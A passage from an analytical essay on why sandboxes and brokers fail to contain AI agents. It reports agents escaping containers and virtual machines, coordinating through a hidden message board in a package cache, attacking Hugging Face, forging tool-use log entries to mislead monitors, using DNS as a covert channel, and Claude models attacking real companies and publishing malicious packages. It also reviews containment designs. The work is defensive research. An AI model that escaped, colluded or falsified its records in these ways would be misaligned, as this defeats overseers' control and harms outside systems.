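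The ability to fetch from outside addresses is harder to remove, because Artifactory needs it to obtain packages. But a package server only needs to contact the registries it copies from. An independent filter on its outgoing connections, like the egress proxies that Anthropic and Vercel built for their sandboxes, could have blocked requests to a bug tracker or a screenshot service. Because Artifactory had a direct route to the internet, each request-forgery flaw gave an agent access to much more than packages.

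Artifactory's size also mattered. It handles many package formats, and agents found flaws in its code for renewing credentials, storing container images and processing Ruby packages. A server that supported only the formats the agents needed would have exposed less code. Package files are also the kind of complicated data that Lefeuvre and colleagues found risky at a boundary.

The last weakness was that every run shared the same stored state. This would have been a problem even without write access, because a cache changes whenever someone requests something new. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents sent messages just by requesting pages with invented names, which Artifactory then stored where others could read them. Each agent's ordinary package requests were also visible to the rest,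 which helped agents realize they were not alone.

Shared state also let one agent change what another might receive. On July 9, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, which interpreted the same request one way when choosing where to store the result and another way when fetching the content. As a result, the server stored an agent's container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substituted image. The hostname flaw in Claude Code's proxy had a similar cause.

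These weaknesses complicate the warning from Anthropic's engineers about home-built layers, because Artifactory was a standard commercial product and still failed repeatedly. It probably failed because OpenAI used it for a job it was not designed to do. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. That is reasonable for coworkers who share packages, but not for thousands of agents that are supposed to work alone. Docker's daemon is a similar case, except that OpenAI deliberately chose Artifactory as its broker.

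In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) blames the design more than the models' abilities. Horatau argues that OpenAI isolated its agents from each other but let them all reach one component with network access, whereas the designers of modern browsers assume that attackers will eventually break the sandbox.

Chromium's renderers also share a component with network access, the browser process, and a browser could hardly work otherwise. But Chromium's developers wrote that process to expect hostile messages, and they still find flaws in it. OpenAI gave the same role to a server built for trusted users, and used it while testing models that were unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Horatau is right about the design, but the models' abilities mattered too, because a less capable model might never have found the flaws.

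### What the independent assessment confirms

OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Their findings strongly support the account of the message board. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board, and found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents posted messages by creating directories, which required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

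The assessment covers the broker's flaws in much less detail. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only the events from July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues put the official start at June 26, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. In one earlier transcript, the first agent believed to have gained administrator access comes across a message board that others were already using. The researchers relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the intrusion. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include checking the company's claims, safeguards or planned fixes. The account of the missed alerts therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements.

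The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the main board, agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

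OpenAI's summary is closer to the independent account than to the company's own technical report. In the summary, OpenAI acknowledges that most of the agents already had the correct flag and that none of their further work improved their scores. Removing published answers from the internet would therefore not have removed the agents' reason for using the broker.

Both investigations found that impossible or very difficult tasks drove agents to the board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the intended vulnerability. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. The figures may be compatible, because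 OpenAI's scorer would accept a flag that an agent had obtained in some other way.

A more serious conflict concerns the records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied. In these cases, an agent appeared to run one command but had secretly arranged for another to run. All the examples they found were small tests. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts it gave the researchers, or if OpenAI did not observe these cases.

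Wijk and colleagues also warn that they could not read most of this material themselves. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out deliberate deception. The estimates of who posted what are probably good enough to establish that a large message board existed, but the judgments about motive are less certain.

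### Which steps the redesign would have stopped

On July 20 OpenAI blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. It required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine and at first denied all outbound network access. Its longer-term design keeps virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code and adds two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxed code can still reach.

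The table compares these measures with the events of May to July. The entry for monitoring is OpenAI's estimate, and the others are inferences from how each step worked.

| Measure | What it would probably have stopped | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing Artifactory | Both message boards, and internet access through Artifactory | Internet access through WebCache in May |
| Virtual-machine sandboxes | Possibly the agents' escape from their containers on July 9 | Messages and outbound requests sent through Artifactory |
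| Network controls across the cluster | Artifactory's connections to unapproved sites | Messages between agents inside Artifactory |
| Restricted and isolated supporting services | Unneeded writes, and the spread from Artifactory to the cluster on July 19 | Flaws in the requests that the services still accept |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | The breach of Hugging Face, if responders had acted on the alert | The flaws in Artifactory |

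Virtual machines would have made the least difference to the attack on Hugging Face, because agents could request web pages through Artifactory without breaking out of their containers. Two agents did gain control of the host machine, but the network controls still held. A stronger sandbox is worth having against future attacks, but it cannot protect a service that is meant to accept requests from inside the sandbox.

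The second network layer would have mattered more, if it also covered the supporting services. OpenAI's earlier controls blocked the containers' direct connections but left Artifactory with a route out. A cluster-wide rule limiting Artifactory to approved registries could have stopped most of the agents' outside requests, even after they had taken over the server. But such a rule works only if a compromised server can't change it, and on July 19 agents gained enough control of the cluster to create new network entry points. OpenAI now plans controls to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

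Neither network layer would have prevented the first message board, because agents exchanged those messages inside a service they were allowed to use. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to remove write access and give each run its own cache, or supply a fixed set of packages that no request can change. This would take more storage and be somewhat less convenient, but it would also have kept the stolen signing key from reaching the agents that found it on July 19.

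OpenAI still allows brokers. High-risk workloads may use a cached internet-access service when a workflow requires it, and other research workloads may use it to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves. OpenAI prohibits high-risk workloads from reaching the internet even indirectly, so the service should return only stored content to them. Preventing one run from affecting what another finds in that store will matter as much as filtering the service's connections.

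## Escapes that did not depend on a broker

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had to go through Artifactory because the company's network controls blocked their direct connections. Other agents have escaped their sandboxes without a proxy or package server to exploit. Some attacked the kernel or the virtual machine, and some found an open connection. These cases are the strongest evidence against treating the broker as the only weak point.

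### Three rounds against a virtual machine

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, against the kind of virtual machine that Dinaburg would normally use to confine an agent. Dinaburg works at the security company Trail of Bits, which had early access to the model. The virtual machine relied on two standard components, KVM and QEMU. KVM, a part of the Linux kernel, lets a guest system run directly on the processor while keeping it separate from the host. QEMU, an ordinary program on the host, imitates the rest of the computer, including its disk, network card and display.

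The agent's goal was to read a file on the host, and it could do anything inside the guest. It worked for hours with little human help. After each round, Dinaburg updated the host's software and let the agent try again.

| Host software | Kind of flaw the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12 Linux with an outdated kernel | A kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier | The host crashed |
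| Debian 12 with all its updates | Two known flaws in QEMU's networking library, with fixes that had not reached Debian's package | Escape |
| The newest QEMU and libraries, built from source | Three zero-days, at least one of them in QEMU, and a KVM flaw with a fix that had not reached Debian's kernel | Escape |

Dinaburg counts all three as escapes, although in the first round the agent's exploit froze the host instead of retrieving the file. Dinaburg has no doubt that the agent would have got it to work with more time. The agent program ran on the host and logged in to the guest, so Dinaburg could restart the machine after a crash and let the agent continue. If the agent had run entirely inside the guest, a crash would have ended its attempt.

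The agent found a known flaw in a printing service on the host, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts individual programs, stopped the attack. The agent also tried to exploit flaws in the processor, which Dinaburg had left unprotected, but the method was too unreliable.

In every round, the agent used at least one flaw that somebody had already fixed. Faster updates would have helped, but before the second round Dinaburg had installed every update Debian offered. Debian had yet to package one of the fixes, and developers had not labeled others as security fixes. A fully updated kernel might have stopped the final attack, but the agent had just found three new flaws and might have found another.

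In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) agrees that an off-the-shelf virtual machine won't contain such an agent, and quotes Dinaburg's explanation: "simply too much attack surface". According to SC Media, Trail of Bits recommends rapid patching, tighter limits on access to the virtual machine, and specialized isolation software such as Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines. The result also weakens the warning from Anthropic's engineers about home-built layers, because QEMU and KVM are old, widely used, and not built by Trail of Bits.

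### QEMU as a broker

Whether this test counts against the broker claim depends partly on whether QEMU is a broker. QEMU fits the narrow definition whenever the guest uses a device that depends on the host. If a program in the guest sends data over the network, QEMU's networking library reads the data and opens a connection from the host, using the privileges of whoever started QEMU. An egress proxy does the same thing, although QEMU's library does not normally filter destinations. The escape through that library was therefore a broker failure, in which the broker mishandled its own memory.

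Other parts of QEMU only imitate the guest's own hardware, such as the circuits that interrupt the processor when a device needs attention. The guest gets nothing from outside through these parts, so a flaw in them is a flaw in the virtual machine's own isolation. At least one of the three zero-days was of this kind. KVM is part of the kernel, so a flaw in it also counts against the claim.

By this count, one round supports the claim and two count mainly against it. The division is a little artificial, because QEMU is one program with one set of privileges, and an attacker gains the same authority by taking control of it through the emulated interrupt hardware as through the network library. If we call the whole of QEMU a broker, as we did with Chrome's graphics process, two of the three rounds involved a broker. The kernel flaw that froze the host did not involve one under either definition.

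QEMU's case also shows why a virtual machine doesn't remove the problem of brokers. Dinaburg points out that a useful guest has to share resources with the host, because users want to see the guest's screen, move files in and out, and usually connect it to a network. Each of these needs a program on the host that accepts data from the guest. Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU with only the features the test required, and the agent still got out.

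### Planted weaknesses in containers

Many agents run in containers, which are a weaker boundary than virtual machines because containers share the host's kernel. In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, introduced a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench and used it to measure how well models can break out of containers (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*).

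Each of its 18 tasks puts a model in a container with a weakness the researchers planted. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that gets out is still confined. To succeed, the model must read a flag stored in the virtual machine, outside the container. It has a shell, usually with root rights inside the container, but no web search. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model to escape but do not reveal the weakness.

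Marchand and colleagues sort the tasks by layer. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages many containers at once. Eight concern the runtime, which sets up and runs each container, and six concern the kernel. The task descriptions allow a rough regrouping into brokers and other components, which the layers don't separate. Difficulty ranges from 1, for tasks that would take an experienced professional under ten minutes, to 5, for tasks that would take an hour or two.

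| What lets the agent out | Tasks | Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings that give the container too much access | 6 | 1 to 3 | A host directory that the container can change |
| A privileged program outside the container | 7 | 1 to 5 | Docker's daemon |
| A bug in the Linux kernel | 5 | 3 to 5 | A missing permission check |

The groups overlap because an agent can use Docker's daemon only if somebody has left it reachable. All six tasks at the two easiest levels involve a configuration mistake, which in two of them exposes a broker. Marchand and colleagues also cite a similar case from outside the benchmark, a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured Docker service on the host and used it to read protected files.

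In the original study, each model had five attempts at each task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, escaping in about half of their attempts. They nearly always succeeded at the two easiest levels, 40% of the time at level 3, and never at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models often matched them on the most obvious configuration mistakes but did much worse on the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, escaped in 16% of attempts. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

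Models also found four routes that the researchers had not intended, none of which needed a flaw in a broker. Two used publicly known default login details for the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel bug from the planted one. But the kernel bugs were there only because the researchers had installed old kernels to reproduce particular flaws, so these escapes don't show what an agent would find on an ordinary computer.

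Marchand and colleagues later tested four newer models on the benchmark: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months after it released Opus 4.5, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 times, and each time its sandbox had stopped responding. If it made the full 90 attempts, its success rate was about 84%, compared with roughly 65% for each of the other three. The newer models may have done better than earlier ones partly because they could process 40 times as much text per attempt.

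Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. By that standard, GPT-5.6-Cyber would have scored two escapes in Dinaburg's test instead of three.

The researchers advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with further restrictions inside it. Dinaburg's test covered escapes from the hypervisor itself, which the benchmark did not, and it suggests that this minimum is no longer enough for the strongest models.

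### Test environments with an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed another incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

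All four incidents happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional target and find a flag. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the connection had been left open after a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
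- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get into its database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.
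- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

No broker failed in these incidents, because the test machines had a direct route to the internet. The incidents still count as sandbox escapes, since the tests were meant to have no internet access. A simple broker might have prevented them. An egress proxy that refused every outside address would have blocked all four attacks, and a package server without upload rights would have let Claude install Python software but not publish any.

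The mistake was basic, and one attempted connection would have exposed it, as with the empty allowlist in Claude Code's proxy. But Anthropic found the January incident only in August, and the two affected organizations that it could reach in July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped reveal the problem.

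In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude apparently believed the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

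This correction doesn't change where the sandbox failed, since the connection was open whatever Claude believed. But it means an operator can't count on the model to stop when the sandbox has a hole. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but describes it as only one of several necessary layers.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the model misused a connection it was allowed to have rather than escaping a sandbox.

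### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a more general doubt about sandboxing. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mostly weighs other people's arguments, but it also points out a danger that strengthening each agent's sandbox doesn't remove. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green starts with the message board in Artifactory's package cache, where instructions from one agent changed what others did.

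Green then replaces the cache with email, Slack or shared documents, and replaces the test runs with personal agents that belong to different people. A message hijacks the agent that reads it, and that agent passes the message on to the next. This arrangement has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs", meaning a malicious program that spreads itself from one computer to another. Green also cites evidence from OpenAI's alignment researchers that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, though Green had not seen one outside a laboratory.

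Green's argument is different from Dinaburg's. In Green's example, the worm spreads because each agent has permission to read and send messages. Every sandbox can work as designed, and the mail server only delivers mail. Calling the mail server a broker would again make the claim about brokers true by definition.

The best reply is that the known incidents involved poor containment, so they are weak evidence of what good containment can do. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, had argued this in July. He thought a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have escaped in a similar way on most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar similarly argues that long-established security fundamentals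 still decide the outcome.

The evidence supports this reply in part. A working network block would have stopped Anthropic's incidents, and a separate cache for each run would have removed the message board that Green starts from. Ptacek's remark about older models fits the easy tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, where small models did nearly as well as large ones. It fits poorly with the harder tasks and with OpenAI's case, where the agents had to find new flaws in Artifactory. Dinaburg's host was better maintained than many, but full updates did not protect it.

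The reply works less well for personal agents. A laboratory can stop its test runs from sharing a cache, but an email assistant that cannot read or send email is useless. Limits on what an agent may do through a permitted channel then matter more than limits on which channels it may use. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, illustrates the difference with an agent that had much the same problem as Hardy's compiler. Its permissions specified which part of a booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

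Green's doubt is therefore justified for agents that have to communicate with strangers. Ptacek and McKerchar have the better argument for agents that can run tests or write code without contacting each other. But containment has to cover every channel. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused the training of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a remote chatbot. Docker's sandboxes had left the same kind of channel unfiltered.

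### How the three kinds of weakness compare

Configuration errors take the least skill to exploit. Even weak models can exploit many of them, and the Claude models in Anthropic's tests did not have to break through anything to reach the internet. These errors are also the easiest to fix, because the operator controls the settings and can test them.

A kernel flaw can let an agent escape a container that has no broker. Exploiting kernel flaws used to require much more skill, but the newest models can do it. An operator usually cannot repair the kernel and has to wait for a patch, which may arrive late or without a warning that it matters for security.

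Broker flaws range from an exposed Docker socket, which takes minutes to exploit, to new memory errors in QEMU. The broker's channel can't be closed the way a connection left open by mistake can, because the sandboxed program can't work without it.

The three kinds often occur together. SharedRoot, the escape from Claude Cowork, needed a kernel flaw in the guest before the overly broad file share could do any harm.

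None of these tests can show how often each kind of weakness causes an escape. That depends on how likely the weakness is to be present and how likely an agent is to exploit it if it is. SandboxEscapeBench measures only the second probability, because the researchers made sure that every weakness was present. With five more kernel tasks, it would have recorded more kernel escapes, even if kernel weaknesses were no more common in practice. As models approach a perfect score on all three groups, the relative frequencies of escapes depend almost entirely on how common the weaknesses are.

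Dinaburg tested only one computer and removed each escape route after the agent used it, which forced the agent to find another. This is good evidence that a capable agent can switch from one kind of flaw to another, but three rounds cannot show which kind it would encounter most often.

Anthropic examined a very large number of real runs, but it searched them for signs of internet access. That search was likely to find open connections and could have missed an escape that stayed off the network. The four incidents it found came from the same misconfiguration at one partner, so they arguably amount to a single error.

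Pasquini and colleagues' survey of 12 penetration-testing agents comes closer to measuring how common the weaknesses are. Its results suggest that configuration errors are common and that some expose a broker. But penetration-testing tools need unusual privileges, and the sample is small. A reliable comparison would need a representative sample of sandboxes in ordinary use, with a record of the weaknesses in each and the escapes that followed.

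## New designs for the agent's trusted helper

Pirch and colleagues argue that well-understood techniques from operating-system security could fix many of the flaws in today's agents. Four systems published in 2026 apply such techniques to the broker. They differ in how much a user still has to trust and in what the agent can ask for. Some of their main ideas come from sandbox research done more than twenty years ago.

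### When a checked name changes its meaning

A broker may check and approve a file's name, then open a different file because the name now refers to something else. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, analysed such flaws after helping to build Janus, a sandbox that worked like a firewall between a program and the operating system. When the program tried to open a file, the kernel paused it and passed the details to Janus, an ordinary process outside the sandbox, which returned "allow" or "deny". On "allow", the kernel resumed the original request.

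A request can come to refer to a different file after Janus approves it but before the kernel carries it out. Suppose the request names a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. Janus follows the link, finds a permitted file and approves the request. If another process then changes the link, the kernel follows it to a forbidden file. Garfinkel found the same weakness when a directory moves, when two processes share the memory that holds the file's name, and when two threads share a current directory.

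Working out the real location first does not solve the problem, because the kernel looks the name up again and it may lead somewhere else by then. Garfinkel describes three attempts to make links safe by forbidding certain uses of them, and each left a gap. Refusing requests can also do harm, because some programs start with high privileges and ask the operating system to remove them, but never check whether it did. If the sandbox refuses that request, the program keeps running with privileges it was supposed to give up.

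Janus checked requests but left the kernel to carry them out. *Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) gave both jobs to one process, which made it a broker. Ostia's kernel component needed only about 200 lines of code because it enforces one fixed rule, that a sandboxed program cannot open files or network connections itself. A library inside the program turns each such call into a message to the broker. The broker checks the policy, opens the file and returns a handle. The program then reads and writes through the handle without further checks, which keeps those operations fast.

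Chromium's Windows broker supplies files in much the same way. It still has to look up a name, and an attacker could try to make that name refer to a different file after the broker checks it but before the broker opens the file. But the broker controls how it opens the file, so its programmers can choose a method that prevents this. Janus's programmers could not do so without putting more code in the kernel.

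### Permission for an object instead of a name

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) argues that many exploits against coding agents repeat this mistake in new places. In the Git flaws in Cursor and Codex, for example, one piece of software checked a name and another later interpreted it.

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), grants permission for the object the broker will actually use. It runs on macOS and confines the whole agent, including the program that calls the language model. The agent can load its own software and send messages to the broker through one socket, but it cannot read the project's files directly.

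The broker handles each request in six stages. Suppose the agent asks to read config.txt, which is a link to .env, a file in which developers often keep passwords:

1. The broker checks the request's digital signature and makes sure that it is not a repeat of an earlier request.
2. It follows the link to .env and notes the number by which the file system identifies that file.
3. It applies the policy to .env. The 26 default rules require approval before an agent reads a file that probably holds credentials.
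4. It holds the request for a human reviewer, who sees that the agent wants to read .env. Approval covers only this request, from this agent, for this file. It expires after ten minutes and works once.
5. It logs the authorization, opens the path one directory at a time without following links, and checks that it has reached the file it identified earlier.
6. It signs a record of the result. Each record includes a digest of the previous one, so later changes to the log are detectable.

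An agent can also have the broker run certain programs, such as Git and Python, or send web requests to listed hosts and ports. Each program runs in a second sandbox that the broker generates from the same policy. That sandbox blocks network access and either prevents the program from starting anything outside its own set of tools or prevents it from starting any new process.

In ZTAC's threat model, an attacker controls everything inside the agent's sandbox and may have planted files in the project beforehand. Users have to trust the kernel, Apple's sandboxing system, the broker, the person who writes the policy and the reviewer. Commey excludes escapes through the kernel or the sandbox, hidden channels such as timing, secrets disguised in traffic to a permitted address, attacks that merely stop the broker from working, and attackers persuading reviewers to approve something harmful.

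Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks and checked whether each achieved its goal, for example by looking for a stolen secret in a server's log. Commey also measured how much ordinary work each configuration could complete.

| Configuration | Successful attacks (of 74) | Single operations completed (of 46) | Multi-step workflows completed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 46 | 7 |
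| Allowlist of tools | 66 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and a sandbox for commands | 56 | 46 | 7 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 43 | 4 |

Both successful attacks on ZTAC sent a disguised secret to a permitted address. ZTAC blocked 58 of the other attacks and held 14 for the reviewer. The reviewer did not act on those 14 in the tests, so whether they would succeed depends on what a real reviewer would do. A reviewer who approved requests as readily as Claude Code's users do would let most of them through. ZTAC shows the reviewer the real file instead of the name the agent chose, but Commey did not study how accurately people decide.

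Ten of the attacks imitated published incidents, including several of Pillar Security's findings and the exposed Docker socket. The ordinary command sandbox stopped four of them. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review. Commey reproduced the mechanisms behind the incidents without running the affected products. The command sandbox also only approximates the ones that companies ship.

When the sandbox around the agent was removed from ZTAC, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded, even though the broker had not changed. Without human approval, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest increase from removing any single defence.

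Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC while building and reviewing it, seven of which were mismatches between a name and an object. In one, an approval covered the text of a request but not the file it referred to, so the file could change after the reviewer agreed. Commey fixed all eight, but finding so many in a system designed around this single problem suggests that others remain. Commey acknowledges that extending the tests kept turning up new aliases.

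Commey's trusted code is 3,164 lines of Rust, not counting outside libraries. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds. Most of that time is spent saving a record that prevents repeated requests, while identifying the object and applying the policy take about 12 microseconds. The programs tested took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC. The broker handles one request at a time, so a long-running program blocks every other agent that shares it.

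### Sandlock's split between kernel and supervisor

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for the commands an agent runs. It needs no administrator rights, container or virtual machine. Its main principle is that the kernel should enforce every rule it can, and the broker, which Wang and Zheng call the supervisor, should make only the decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs.

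Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel fixed rules about which directories the command may read or write and which network ports it may use. The kernel enforces these through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program restrict itself. A seccomp filter blocks other dangerous system calls. When the command opens a file, the kernel usually decides whether to allow it without involving the supervisor, so there is no separate check for an attacker to exploit.

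Suppose the policy permits connections only to certain hosts. When the command tries to connect, the kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. Changing the original address during the check therefore has no effect. Ostia takes the same approach, but it uses its own kernel code where this design uses a notification feature of the Linux kernel.

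Starting another program is harder to supervise because the kernel reads the program's arguments again after the supervisor approves them. Sandlock pauses every process that could change those arguments until the kernel has read them. If it cannot pause them all, it refuses the request.

Sandlock looks up each permitted hostname once, at the start, and then compares addresses. It does not allow patterns, such as one that matches every host under a domain. This avoids the cause of the hostname flaw in Claude Code. But several sites can share an address, so Sandlock can also check the host, path and type of each web request. This check works on encrypted requests only if the command accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic.

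A developer can also split a job into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data but have no network access, while another uses the network but can't read that data, with only a pipe connecting them. This helps with the leaks that ZTAC failed to stop, as long as the first stage does not pass the secret along. Sandlock does not check what goes through the pipe.

Wang and Zheng assume that the command may be malicious, but they trust the kernel, the supervisor and the agent program that starts the command. ZTAC does not trust the agent program. Wang and Zheng's threat model excludes kernel flaws, hidden channels, attackers who already have high privileges on the machine, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. They still recommend small virtual machines for running hostile code from many customers on shared machines.

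The evidence for Sandlock's security is thin. Sandlock gave the expected result in all ten reported checks, which tested, for example, whether a command could read a forbidden file or connect to an unlisted host. These checks show that the basic rules work, but they do not test how well Sandlock withstands a determined attacker.

The performance results are stronger. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a command's start, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same short command. The Redis database ran as fast under Sandlock as it did without a sandbox, within the variation between runs. Sending a small message through the supervisor and receiving a reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which hardly matters when a call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of Rust, roughly twice as many as ZTAC's trusted code.

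### SideKernel and the convenience of a virtual machine

SideKernel (Prasakis, 2026) runs Claude Code on a Mac inside a microVM, a virtual machine with a stripped-down Linux kernel. Prasakis treats usability as part of security because a sandbox can't protect people who refuse to run it.

When a developer enters a command in a project folder, SideKernel starts a temporary virtual machine and shares that folder with it. The agent can then ask the host for several things:

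- It can request a file from outside the project. The user has to approve each request in a window on the Mac.
- It can call Claude's servers. A proxy on the host adds the login credentials, so they stay outside the virtual machine except briefly during a first login there.
- It can offer a network service, such as a test website. SideKernel detects the new port and makes it available on the Mac automatically.
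- It can use the internet. A switch blocks all outside traffic except to Claude's servers, and the user has to approve turning access back on.

Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile and fully controls the virtual machine. The host should then protect the user's other files and programs. But Prasakis accepts that the agent can read, change or destroy anything in the project folder and can expose a malicious service through a forwarded port. The network switch has no list of other permitted destinations, so an agent that needs a package server must have access to the whole internet.

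Users have to trust macOS, Apple's virtualization software and SideKernel's programs on the host, including the parts that share files, forward ports and add credentials. Prasakis bases the case for SideKernel's security on this architecture, but the implementation has had no formal security review. Dinaburg's agent escaped from a different kind of virtual machine, so that result does not directly apply to SideKernel, but it is a reason not to rely on the architecture alone.

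The evaluation measured convenience, not performance. Prasakis ran 23 tests on five sandboxes, each checking for a built-in way to do something developers want, such as pasting an image or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Prasakis designed the tests and built one of the products, and acknowledges the risk of bias.

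These tests also count features whether or not they are secure. Docker Sandboxes passed the tests for limiting outgoing connections and for storing custom secrets, the same two features that its 2026 flaws undermined.

### Airlock and a separate machine for the broker

In most designs, an agent that breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the host also gains control of the broker. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) try to keep the broker working even then by placing the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the broker in another. The processor and its firmware hide a confidential virtual machine's memory from the host's operating system.

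Airlock builds on OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running and supervising agents. The user supplies a network policy, a file policy and any credentials the agent needs. The firmware then sets up a region of memory that only the two virtual machines can use, and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. Instead, the broker's machine provides the agent's operating system with a socket device and a file system.

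When the agent opens a connection, the request goes to the broker through the shared memory. The broker checks the destination and the type of request, opens the connection through its own network card, and passes the data back. The agent has only fake credentials, which the broker replaces with real ones in requests to approved destinations. File requests also go to the broker's machine, which works out each path without following links outside the shared directory, applies the file policy, and records the rights it granted when it opened the file.

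Enforcing the file policy on a separate machine would address the main weakness behind SharedRoot, the escape from Claude Cowork, because that machine would keep enforcing the policy even after an attacker had taken over the agent's kernel.

Airlock also sends its logs to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger has recorded it. If an attacker takes over the broker, they can write false entries from then on but cannot rewrite earlier ones. Airlock sends records of file access every two seconds by default, so an attacker might suppress those not yet sent.

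The threat model is the broadest of the four. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may control its whole virtual machine and that the host may help it. They still trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the broker's machine, which includes a complete Linux kernel. Airlock adds about 12,600 lines of code, some of it in components that users do not have to trust. The broker must also process complicated file and network messages from the agent, and a serious error in the code that handles them would defeat both policies.

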